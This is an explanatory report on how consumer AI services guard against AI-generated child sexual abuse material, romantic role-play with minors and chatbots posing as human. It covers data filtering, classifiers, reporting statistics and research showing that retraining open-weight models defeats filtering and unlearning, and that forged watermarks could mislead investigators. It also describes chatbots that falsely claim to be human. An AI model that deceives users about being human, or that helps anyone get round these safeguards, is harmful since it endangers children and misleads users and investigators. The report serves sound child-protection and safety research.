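# Safeguards in consumer AI against child sexual abuse material, romantic role-play with minors and posing as human

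## What the three safeguards are meant to prevent

Consumer AI services are the assistants, companion chatbots and image generators that companies offer to the general public through websites and apps. A companion chatbot is designed to simulate a lasting relationship, such as friendship or romance. Three of the misuses these companies try to prevent have led to new laws, lawsuits and considerable engineering work: the production of child sexual abuse material, romantic or sexual role-play with users under 18, and chatbots that claim to be human. Companies use largely the same tools against all three, but they need very different information to apply each rule, and many of the failures stem from those differences.

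### Abuse material, with and without a real child

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, video or other depictions that sexually exploit a person under 18, though legal definitions vary by country. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) defines it to include a holiday photograph of a child that "nudify" software has altered to make the child appear naked, a new image of a child whose past abuse was filmed, and a picture of a child who does not exist.

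The first two cases have clear victims. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the national hotline for such reports, counts more than 275 direct victims whom investigators identified in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the offender was someone in the child's life. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK charity that finds and removes CSAM, follows the case of a woman it calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and the images spread. She is now in her twenties, and the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes free, downloadable models that offenders trained on those images to make new images. Offenders can also use fake images for extortion, since a threat to send an image to a child's classmates works whether or not the image is genuine.

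Sexual images of children who do not exist are a harder case. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri argued in 2018, before current image generators, that making and using such material may not be inherently harmful when no real child is involved, and that it might divert some people from abusing a child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues raise several objections. A model may have learned from abuse images of real children even when its output shows none. LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, contained links to CSAM, and early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion learned from at least some illegal material. Police who find a photorealistic image have to establish whether there is a child to rescue, and convincing fakes take time away from that work. Teenagers also use these tools to make images of their classmates, which the older debate about adult users did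 not consider. The material may also lead people to commit worse offences.

That last claim has the weakest support, and research has not settled it either way. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 people who used CSAM on the dark web, in which 44% said that viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with a child and 37% said they had done so. But the survey concerned CSAM in general, its respondents were already users, and it cannot separate the effect of the material from the traits of people who look for it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues acknowledge older population studies in which wider access to pornography coincided with fewer sexual offences, but note that these are natural experiments and hard to interpret. They also leave room for research on whether some tightly controlled material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, might help a few people avoid offending.

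A consumer service does not need to settle how generated images affect what viewers go on to do, because the images burden investigators either way. A company also has no way to check that a generated face does not belong to a real child, so in practice nobody could apply a rule that allowed such images of "fictional" children.

### Role-play with minors, and posing as human

In role-play, a chatbot takes on a persona with a name and a personality, and the user writes to it as if to a person. The second safeguard is meant to prevent that persona from acting as the romantic or sexual partner of a user under 18. The worry is about the relationship itself, even if it may involve no images or explicit words. A partner that writes as fluently as an adult and is available at any hour could treat a child's sexual attention as normal and give a lonely teenager reasons to keep coming back. The issue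 became public through Meta's internal chatbot rules, which had permitted romantic talk with children, and through families' lawsuits against the companion service Character.AI.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026 quotes OpenAI's rules for teenage users, under which the model should not enable first-person sexual or violent role-play with a minor "even if it is non-graphic and non-explicit", suggest that it has feelings for the user, or imply that it has a body. A filter that looks only for explicit language would miss most violations of these rules.

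When an adult asks a chatbot to play a child in a sexual scene, the ban on child sexual abuse material applies, rather than the safeguard against romantic role-play with minors. Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts have found chatbots on the open web that offer such scenes and display AI-generated abuse images alongside them.

A chatbot that poses as human deceives people about who is giving them advice, showing them affection or asking them for money. People judge all three partly by who they think is involved, so they will misjudge them if they believe a person is typing. This matters most on companion services, where the supposed person is the product. An assistant can have a name or a warm voice without deceiving anyone, but it is deceptive for a chatbot to answer falsely when a user sincerely asks whether it is human, or for a company to design the service so that users never think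 to ask. The usual remedy is an AI disclosure, a statement that the user is dealing with an AI.

Romantic role-play with minors and posing as human can overlap. For example, a persona that tells a fourteen-year-old it misses her and wishes it could hold her hand is engaging in romantic role-play with a minor while also falsely suggesting that it has a body.

### What a company has to find out

The CSAM ban depends only on the content, so it applies to every user, whatever their age or stated purpose, even if they call the scene fiction. This makes it the simplest of the rules to state, but a person or an automated system still has to judge whether a figure in a generated image looks sixteen or twenty, and whether a photograph of a toddler in the bath is a family snapshot.

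Whether romantic role-play is allowed depends on the user's age as well as the content. A service may write a love scene for a thirty-year-old but not the same scene for a fifteen-year-old. A company could detect romantic language perfectly and still fail to protect a child who had entered the wrong birth year and was therefore treated as an adult.

The rule about posing as human depends on what the user means. A novelist who has told the assistant to play a ship's captain may ask "Are you a real person?" in the middle of a scene and want the answer "Aye, flesh and blood." A man who has been confiding in a companion chatbot for a month may ask the same question because he has begun to wonder. The chatbot has to work out from the conversation whether the user set up a fiction and whether the user has now stepped out of it. A persona that the company wrote does not permit the chatbot to claim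 to be human, because the user did not ask for the pretence and may not know about it.

The detectors behind these safeguards should not all be set to the same sensitivity, because their mistakes harm people in different ways. A company that wrongly decides an image is CSAM may report an innocent parent to the police. If it mistakes an adult for a child, the adult is annoyed and loses some features. A chatbot that takes a sincere question about whether it is human as part of a story deceives the user. If it takes a character's question as sincere, it spoils the scene.

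### The layers of a consumer service

Protection begins with the training data. Developers collect billions of images and pieces of text from the web. Before training, they can exclude sites known to host abuse, remove files whose digital fingerprints match a list of known abuse images (hash matching), and run a classifier, a model that scores how likely a file is to belong to a forbidden category. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that some developers also remove adult pornography because of concept fusion. A model that has learned about children and, separately, about sexual acts may be able to combine them. Filtering the data is the only layer that can keep an image model from having an ability at all. It does little to prevent the other two harms. Developers cannot remove romance from everything people have written, and a language model trained mostly on human writing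 learns to speak as a human unless someone trains it otherwise.

During training, developers show the model examples of requests it should refuse and of honest answers about what it is, and reward it for behaving accordingly. This leads the model to refuse most direct requests and shapes how it responds in conversation. The results are especially difficult to check for CSAM. Kale and colleagues explain that prompting a model for such images is itself illegal in the United States, so developers test on harmless stand-ins or skip the test.

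The next layer is the written instructions, including the persona, which the company places in front of every conversation and the user normally never sees. Instructions are easy to write, and a company can change them within hours or use different ones for different accounts, for example by forbidding romance wherever the user is a minor. But models don't always follow them. This is also the one layer that can introduce the harm, if someone writes a persona that flirts with everybody or insists it is a 24-year-old woman from Leeds.

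An input classifier scores the user's request before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer or image before the user sees it. Because the output classifier scores what the model produced, it can flag prohibited content even when the request was phrased innocently. Classifiers work best when a single item is enough to identify a violation, as with an abuse image. They are less reliable when a conversation turns romantic over two hundred messages, and they cannot determine a user's age from a sentence.

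A service has to determine a user's age through account measures such as declared birth dates, identity checks, predictions from behaviour and links to a parent's account. Account measures, which also include warnings and bans, largely work by adjusting the other layers. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, as a "collection of settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features" that switches on for accounts OpenAI knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. It is not a separate model. If OpenAI mistakes a teenager for an adult, the whole collection stays off.

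Finally, human reviewers check what the classifiers flagged, overturn mistakes, and confirm which cases should lead to a ban or a report to NCMEC. They can stop a second offence but rarely the first. There are never enough reviewers for the volume of material, and the work can traumatise them.

The full set of safeguards applies only when the model runs on the company's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home, where the only safeguards left are the effects of data filtering and training, some of which can be undone by retraining. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, offenders who generate CSAM still prefer such models, and some dark web forums ban members who use hosted services because they fear the company could trace them. This is decent evidence that monitoring deters committed offenders. It also means that safeguards in consumer products mostly affect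 other people, such as those acting on impulse or curiosity, or a teenager with a grudge and a class photo. This group is much larger, and hosted services can fail to stop them on a large scale, as xAI's did in the Grok image episode.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags.

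Suppose an image service receives 100,000 requests in a day, and 100 of them seek abuse material. The classifier flags 300 requests, of which 90 are true cases. Its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and its precision is 90 out of 300, or 30%. If the same classifier runs on a service where only 10 requests in 100,000 seek abuse material, it catches 9 of them, so recall is still 90%. The number of innocent requests is nearly the same, so it still raises about 210 false alarms. Precision falls to 9 out of 219, about 4%, because true cases are rarer, even though the classifier is just as accurate on each kind of request. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more true cases.

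Amazon told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that it scans public web data for known CSAM before using the data to build its models. In 2025 the scan flagged 1,098,047 items, and Amazon removed them all and reported them to NCMEC. According to Amazon's transparency report, human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and found that the other 99.60% were false positives, which is a precision of 0.4%. Because Amazon had scanned billions of items, the scan still wrongly flagged fewer than one innocent file in a thousand. Its recall is unknown because Amazon gives no count of what the scan missed. These results may be perfectly acceptable for cleaning a dataset, since losing a million harmless files out of billions makes almost no difference. But the reports were close to useless to a child protection hotline. Amazon says it has improved the detection in 2026.

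### How much of it there is

The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Analysts placed 65% of the videos in Category A, the most severe class in UK practice, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. In October 2026, Pandey reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that there were 6,310 images in the first half of the year, against 4,512 in all of 2025, excluding videos. AI material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. Because its analysts see only what they receive or can search for, which excludes private devices and encrypted exchanges, the growth is more informative than the totals.

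Children are also reporting more sexual imagery of themselves that they believe is fake. Under-18s in the UK can ask Report Remove, a confidential helpline, to take down sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

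The American figures are far larger, but most of the more than 440,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025 did not concern AI-generated material. Kale and colleagues, like much of the press, describe them as if they did. About 380,000 came from Amazon's scans of training data, and Amazon said that none of those concerned AI-generated images, according to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* put the share of reports with no AI-generated CSAM at nearly 80%. Both commentaries took Amazon's files to be known abuse images of real victims, but the later review confirmed only 4,376 for the entire year.

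For 2025 as a whole NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports and broke them down as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training-data detections, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users who applied AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate CSAM | 30,000+ |
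| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000+ |

A later version of the page leaves out Amazon, gives a total of more than 400,000, and raises the unclear group to more than 200,000. Across the three kinds of user misuse, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-generated CSAM, out of 21.3 million reports of every kind. This is the best available figure for misuse. In four-fifths of these misuse reports, people put an existing abuse file into an AI tool, which suggests that checking uploads matters at least as much as checking prompts. The unclear group is larger than the misuse total, so the real number could be much higher.

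No comparable count exists for romantic role-play with minors or for chatbots that pose as human, because no law requires such incidents to be reported to a central hotline. Surveys can measure how many children are exposed. In a 2026 survey cited by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40% named ChatGPT, far more than any other. The survey includes children as young as nine, but ChatGPT's teen mode is for users aged 13 and over.

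## Keeping abuse material out of training data and image models

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures, often billions of them, which developers mostly collect from the web. Once trained, it starts from random noise and changes it step by step into a picture that fits a written description. It can produce things that appeared many times in its training data, and often combinations that never appeared there. A developer who wants a model that cannot produce CSAM therefore has to control what goes into the training data.

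### Cleaning a dataset

The cheapest step is for a developer to list sites known to host abuse images and set its crawler, the program that collects web pages, to skip them. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) compiles progress reports from eleven AI companies for Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for detecting CSAM. Thorn did not audit the answers, so they are evidence only of what companies say they do. Mistral AI, a French developer, says it excludes domains associated with illegal content. Google takes many of its datasets from sources that already have child safety protections, such as its search index, from which it removed more than a million web addresses for CSAM in 2024. Meta skips its own filtering if humans have reviewed a whole dataset, or if it has evidence that the source platform screens for CSAM with standard tools. Relying on the platform's screening saves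 work, but any CSAM the platform missed remains in the data Meta uses.

A list of known sites misses abuse images on unidentified sites and ordinary image hosts, so the next step is hash matching. Developers can get lists of known fingerprints from hotlines such as NCMEC without ever holding the images. A fingerprint that depends on every bit of the file won't match a resized copy. Image-matching systems therefore tend to use fingerprints that change only slightly when the picture does, and the developer decides how close two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A looser setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Amazon deliberately chose an "over-inclusive threshold", which produces a high percentage of false positives, a spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

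Hash matching cannot find images that nobody has catalogued. Developers use classifiers for those, but the law restricts how they can train them. Kale and colleagues write that US companies generally may not hold CSAM or train on it. In some cases, companies may keep numerical summaries of abuse images detected on their own platforms and train a detector on those, but they need a partnership with a hotline or the police to access the images themselves. Google reports using child safety classifiers despite these limits. Other developers rely on a general filter for nudity or sexual content. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to apply one to images from web crawls and was still setting up hash matching, though it released no models that output images in the period the report covers. Mistral removes all nudity without reviewing what the filter caught, partly to spare its staff from seeing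 it.

A nudity filter is an imperfect substitute for CSAM detection. Portnoff and Simpson point out that CSAM has characteristics that other nude images may lack, such as low production quality and attempts to hide the location. They add that exploitative images of children may involve no nudity. Mistral reports that it has audited 100% of its datasets for CSAM, but that figure refers to its nudity filtering.

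The last step is to avoid putting pictures of children in the same dataset as adult sexual content, even if every picture is legal. Thorn and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, recommended this in 2024, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that pledged to follow their recommendations. Separating the two requires one detector for sexual content and another for age, and the age detector is usually less accurate. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, says its sexual content detector is about 95% accurate and its age estimation tools generally do worse. Metaphysic also has an unusually easy job, because studios supply all its footage and human moderators look at every item, which would be impossible for five billion pictures from the web.

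### What developers found when they looked

The best-known discovery came in 2023, when David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found CSAM in LAION-5B. The dataset lists web addresses and captions, and developers download the images themselves. Anyone who had downloaded the whole set might therefore have received abuse images without knowing it. Correcting the list does not affect copies people have already downloaded or models they have already trained.

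Large developers now scan their own data for CSAM. Google reported finding "a number of instances" in datasets it was preparing in 2025. OpenAI told Bloomberg, in an investigation carried by The Star, that its scans had found suspected CSAM. Both companies sent what they found to NCMEC. Meta said it searches its data but did not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, said that "if you hoover up a ton of the Internet, you're going to get" such material, and that the number of companies asking Thorn to help clean their datasets had risen markedly over the previous year.

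Amazon's roughly one million reports get most of the attention for their number and false positives, but even the correct matches lacked the details needed to act on them. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, said the reports contained almost nothing about where the images came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. NCMEC therefore could not get the originals taken down, and the police had nobody to look for. The other companies together sent only a handful of reports, but these had enough detail for NCMEC to pass on. Amazon replied that the data came from external sources and that it did not have the missing details. According to *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. McNulty is not a hostile outsider, since Amazon helps fund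 NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

Deleting an abuse image from a training set protects the model but leaves the original on the web, where it continues to harm the child. A developer that stores the web address of each picture it downloads can delete its copy and also report where the original is. Storing the addresses takes little work, and public datasets such as LAION-5B consist mostly of such records. Amazon has not explained how it obtained the data or why the addresses were missing.

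Outsiders can rarely tell which of these steps a developer took. Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Five had no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's risks and tests. Of the nine that had one, only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora video models discussed CSAM. Developers may have safeguards they did not document, but the public then has to rely on the company's word that they exist.

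### Concept fusion

Even if a developer deletes every abuse image, the dataset still contains many ordinary photographs of children and, unless the developer filters it out, a good deal of pornography. US law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18, and concept fusion can let a model combine the two parts of that definition even if it learned them from separate pictures. The same ability makes these models useful, because it lets them draw combinations that were not in their training data, such as an astronaut on a horse.

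Kale and colleagues demonstrated concept fusion with harmless stand-ins. They trained small image models on photographs of celebrities' faces that included blonde people without glasses and people with glasses who were not blonde, but no blonde people in glasses. The models still produced blonde people in glasses. How often they did depended heavily on the number of examples. With 750 pictures of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the outputs showed the combination, and with 1,000 pictures about 1.5% did.

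This sharp threshold is moderately good news for data cleaning, because it suggests that a model trained on few enough examples of one concept will rarely combine it with the other. But those figures measure how often the combination appeared when nobody was trying to produce it. In a second experiment, with black hair in place of blonde, the team steered the models towards the combination. With 64 pictures of people in glasses, it appeared in roughly a tenth of outputs, and with 250 it appeared in more than a quarter. The second experiment is the relevant one for CSAM, since the people a developer worries about will be trying to generate it. Web-scale datasets are so large that leaving only 64 examples of anything common would take a nearly perfect filter. However, hair and glasses on a neatly cropped face are about as easy to combine as any two concepts, and the threshold may be higher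 for harder pairs.

A developer who wants to rule out the combination has to remove one of its elements from the training data. The most drastic option is to remove all images of people. Alex Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2022, and their model could no longer generate pictures of people, harmful or harmless. Few consumers would want an image generator with that limitation.

Many developers remove adult content instead. A company that does not want to offer pornography loses little by doing this. But "sexually explicit" has no clear boundary, and a filter must classify every painted nude, medical photograph and swimwear advertisement. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images that an automatic score rated as probably unsafe for work, but researchers later showed that the models could still produce sexually explicit pictures.

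The remaining option is to remove images of children from the training data. Age is a clearer criterion than explicitness, although it is hard to judge from a picture. Policy documents had recommended separating children from sexual content for more than a year before anyone measured the effect of removing images of children.

### How well does removing children work?

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) made that measurement in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They began with detection, since a filter can remove only what it recognises. They counted any depiction of a person under 18 as a child, including drawings and pictures that show only part of a body, because a model can learn the shape of a child from a statue. They then tried more than 20 automatic detection methods on two samples of images that humans had labelled. One had 10,000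 images from CC3M, a fairly tidy collection of captioned web images, and the other had 2,000 from LAION-Face, a messier collection of pictures with human faces.

Some methods estimated age from faces or bodies. Some asked a model that can interpret images a question about the picture. Others checked only the caption, using either a list of up to 556 words that refer to children or a large language model. The best results for each type of input were as follows.

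| Dataset | What the method used | Children found (recall) | Childless images wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

Captions are a weak guide because people don't describe everything in a picture, but they reveal some children whom the image methods miss. The best method on CC3M flagged a picture if either the image or the caption suggested a child, so it also combined the false positives of both. For example, a crude search for "brat" flags every caption that contains the word "celebration".

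A detector that finds 94% of the images of children can still leave millions of them in a large dataset. Suppose a developer has a billion images and 5% of them, or 50 million, show children. The detector would remove 47 million and leave 3 million, which is more than enough for a model that can learn to combine concepts from a few dozen or a few hundred examples.

The filter also removes a lot of harmless material. It removed 27.2% of the pictures in CC3M, although only about 7% show children. Filtering two billion images one at a time with the best methods would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. Using many processors at once is faster but costs more. Creţu and colleagues could not afford the best method for LAION-Face and used a cheaper one that found 87.3% of the children, which left about 519,000 pictures of them in the data.

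### Training on the filtered data

To test whether filtering out the detected material changed what a model could do, the team trained image models from scratch, using the design of the first Stable Diffusion models. For each dataset, they trained one model on the complete version and another on the filtered version. All other settings were the same, so any difference had to come from the filtering.

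The researchers could not test for CSAM itself, for ethical and legal reasons, so they used "a child wearing glasses" as a lawful stand-in. The child is the concept that the filter tries to remove, and the glasses represent the sexual content. They chose glasses because these, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer takes the person for a child. Paid raters rated their confidence that each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. An attempt counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

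The team measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs. Let r be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − r, and if attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n

and the difficulty is the smallest n for which this reaches a chosen probability. Creţu and colleagues chose 95%. If r is 25%, for instance, ten attempts give a 94.4% chance of success and eleven give 95.8%, so the difficulty is eleven.

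For the filtered models, the difficulty was 12 with CC3M and 9 with LAION-Face, falling to 9 and 7 when the team put more effort into its requests. The filtering did have an effect, since raters' confidence in pictures from the filtered models was more than two points lower on the scale. But by the formula, a difficulty of 12 implies that between a fifth and a quarter of attempts succeeded, and a dozen attempts take a few minutes.

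A developer could set a standard for how difficult misuse must be. Creţu and colleagues suggest choosing a very long time, such as 20 years, and requiring that altering the model and making all the necessary attempts together take longer than that. For example, if each attempt took ten seconds and nobody altered the model, 20 years would allow about 63 million attempts, and the success rate would have to be below roughly one in 21 million. The filtered models fell far short of this standard.

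Raters judged the children in the filtered models' pictures to be about 15 on average, compared with between 7 and 8 for the unfiltered models. The filter therefore came closer to preventing pictures of young children than the number of attempts suggests, and some of the "successes" must have been figures whom another viewer would take for young adults. Legally, however, a sexual image of a fifteen-year-old is also CSAM.

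The team then considered someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, and can train it further. The retrained filtered model needed only one more attempt than the unfiltered model with CC3M, and the same number with LAION-Face. The average age fell to about 11 and 10. Filtering also made no significant difference when the team adapted the models to show a particular child. For ethical reasons, only five internal raters judged those pictures, so the team could have missed a modest effect.

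Perhaps this happened only because the filter had missed some children. To find out, the team needed a concept that was certainly absent from a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a green cat from Pokémon that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. None of the prompts they tried produced the character. After a small amount of further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for a small cat, which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85.

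The Sprigatito test is the most informative part of the study because it separates closed models from open-weight ones, which people often treat alike. A perfect filter might well work for a closed model, where users can only send requests to the company's computers, but no filter comes close to perfect. Even a perfect filter fails for an open-weight model, because users can download the weights. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

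### The cost to harmless pictures

Removing children from a dataset also removes much of what surrounds them in photographs. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face data had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because playground pictures with a face in them usually show a child. Prompts for "mother" produced older women. The LAION-Face model also produced more paintings and fewer photographs for "woman" and "mother". The researchers had the impression that more of the mothers wore head coverings, but they did not test this.

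Standard quality scores barely reflected these shifts. They average over a wide range of subjects, so a model can get worse at drawing mothers and playgrounds and still score about the same. A filter with fewer false alarms repaired some of the shifts on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M. The researchers expect the difficulty to shrink with larger datasets, which would contain more pictures of playgrounds without children. They do not expect the skew in who gets drawn to go away, because it depends on which pictures the filter removes, not how many remain.

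An image generator that cannot draw children will produce some odd playgrounds, and a company may well accept that. But it also cannot help a teacher who wants a picture of children for a reading exercise, or a parent who wants one for a birthday card. This is probably a large part of why most companies prefer to filter adult content instead.

### How far the results carry over

The models in the study are small by commercial standards. The researchers argue that their results therefore overstate how well filtering would work for commercial models, since the same filter leaves more images of children in a larger dataset, and a stronger model learns more from them. The results from the two datasets fit this argument, as difficulty was lower with the larger one.

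The study may also understate what a developer could achieve. Glasses are common, and the team left them all in the data. A developer could make both children and adult sexual content scarce by removing most images of each, a combination the study did not test. Creţu and colleagues also acknowledge that CSAM is more complex to depict than a face with glasses. They cannot say whether this makes it harder for a model to generate, because testing it would be a crime.

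The study also tests filtering alone, whereas a hosted service has classifiers that check requests and outputs. Each additional attempt gives the company another chance to notice the misuse, so raising the number of attempts needed from a handful to a dozen could help more on a monitored service than on an unmonitored one, though nobody has measured how much.

### Repairing, locking and marking a model

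A developer may discover abuse images in a dataset after releasing the model trained on it, as happened with LAION-5B. The surest remedy, described by Kale and colleagues, is to delete the images and retrain the model from scratch. This can be prohibitively expensive for a large model, and the people who discover the problem often did not build the model and cannot make its developer retrain it.

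Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove knowledge from a trained model, which they call unlearning. The usual methods adjust the model's weights to suppress a concept. They need only a description of the concept in words, which is a considerable advantage when the images are illegal to possess. But the model may still contain the knowledge, and these methods offer at best a probability that it is gone. Other researchers have recovered suppressed concepts with carefully chosen prompts. Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM calls for exact unlearning, which guarantees that the abuse images have no remaining effect on the output.

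Exact unlearning would mean a great deal to survivors, who could know that a model no longer draws on pictures of their abuse. But it would not make the model safe, because a model that had never seen those images could still produce CSAM through concept fusion. A developer would need another method to remove that ability.

Kale and colleagues consider resistance to harmful retraining the most important open problem, because most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, whose other safeguards users can remove. Self-destructing models are trained to get worse if someone tries to teach them a forbidden task. Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed this method for classifiers in 2023, and others have since tried similar methods on image generators.

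The technique is a poor fit for CSAM so far. The model would have to remain trainable on images of children (for a picture-book illustrator, say) and perhaps on adult nudity (for a life-drawing app), but stop working if someone trained it on both. Kale and colleagues found hardly any work on blocking a combination while allowing its parts. Existing methods also focus on full retraining and do much less against the partial retraining that offenders generally use, which takes less computing power. A developer also usually has to practise on the forbidden task to make a model resist it, which here would require CSAM.

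Provenance marks can help investigators identify an image as AI-generated and sometimes trace it to a particular model, though they don't prevent anyone from making it. This helps the police decide whether there is a child to look for and lets developers find out that their models are producing abuse material. The simplest mark is metadata, a label stored in the image file. The industry has a common standard for these labels, called C2PA, but they are easy to lose or remove. A watermark embeds a signal in the picture itself. According to Portnoff and Simpson, Google requires its applications that generate audio or images to include a robust mark such as its SynthID watermark. Meta combines metadata with visible and invisible watermarks but concedes that these may not withstand deliberate removal.

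The usual watermark is even weaker on open-weight models, because separate code adds it and the user controls that code. Some researchers have built the watermark into the model's weights instead. Kale and colleagues report that, in the designs so far, watermarks that better survive retraining and erasure also tend to be easier to copy onto other images. A forged watermark could do far more harm here than in most uses of AI images, because an offender could put an AI watermark on a photograph of real abuse and investigators might then set the photograph aside.

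Partly edited images present a similar problem without any forgery. If someone uses AI to change the background of a real abuse photograph, an "AI-generated" watermark correctly records that AI was used but wrongly suggests that no real child was abused. Kale and colleagues want marks that record which parts of an image a model changed, but robust versions do not exist yet. Until they do, investigators can treat a mark as a clue about which tool someone used, but should not treat it as evidence that no child was involved.

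### Would existing methods be enough?

Kale and colleagues discuss the objection that none of this requires new science. Cleaning data, filtering content, testing models and monitoring them after release are the standard methods against every kind of AI misuse, including disinformation and extremist propaganda. On this view, companies should apply these methods more thoroughly and consistently before anyone funds research into self-destructing models.

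They reply that the standard methods require developers to look at the harmful material, train on it and try to make the model produce it. A team working on disinformation can do all three, but for CSAM the law and basic decency rule them out for nearly everyone. Hotlines are allowed to hold the images but not to generate new ones to test a model. The police are allowed to do both but often lack the money or the technical staff. So a method that works well elsewhere may be impossible to build or check for CSAM, and some problems need methods that don't use the material.

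The reply is convincing for open-weight models. The Sprigatito test shows that even if an existing method, filtering, worked perfectly, its protection would not survive retraining. The reply is less convincing for hosted services, where much of the evidence points to ordinary methods applied badly. Amazon could have recorded where its pictures came from using existing methods, and the companies that publish no model card could write one now. Better detection of children would also help hosted services, and it is a hard but familiar kind of engineering problem.

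The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar position. In December 2025 it published a protocol with Thorn that sets out what developers and the platforms that host models should do with current methods. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data among the unsolved technical problems and warns that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models. The protocol is a recommendation, and when an MP asked in January 2026 whether the government would make it mandatory, the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to existing law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

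Some critics would instead change the law so that approved testers could use the standard methods on CSAM, as they do elsewhere. The UK has begun to do this. Kale and colleagues support such access but think it must be combined with new techniques. Through legal testing, a developer could learn before release that a model can produce abuse material, then fix the model or keep it on its own servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer do either.

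## Detecting abuse requests and images in use

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check every request before the model acts on it and every result before the user sees it. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a child at a swimming pool and asks an image generator to change it. The service compares the photograph with fingerprints of known abuse images and runs a classifier to detect uncatalogued ones. A second classifier scores the written request. If these checks find no problem, the request goes to the model, which may still refuse it. If the model makes a picture, the service checks that too before showing it. Human reviewers look at what the software flagged.

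Most people who ask an AI service to edit a photo want something innocent, such as removing a stranger from the background. The service has to detect a rare offence among many ordinary requests, and its mistakes depend on both how the company defines the offence and how good the classifiers are.

### How companies word the ban

OpenAI bans "exploiting, endangering, or sexualizing anyone under 18 years old" (*Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, 2025). Forbidden uses include grooming, sexual role-play involving minors, and CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated". Runway, which makes AI video tools, similarly bans content that depicts, facilitates or promotes child sexual abuse "or the sexualization of children" (McDowell, *Our Approach to Child Safety*, 2026).

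Both companies use a broader term than the law does. The US definition of CSAM requires sexually explicit conduct, but a picture or a paragraph can sexualise a child without depicting any. The broader wording lets a company refuse a request without first deciding whether the result would be a crime. But "sexualise" has no precise boundary, so a classifier has to learn it from examples that people labelled by judgement.

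The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, includes generating CSAM in a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions. Google's generative AI policy, as revised in December 2024, bans content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation.

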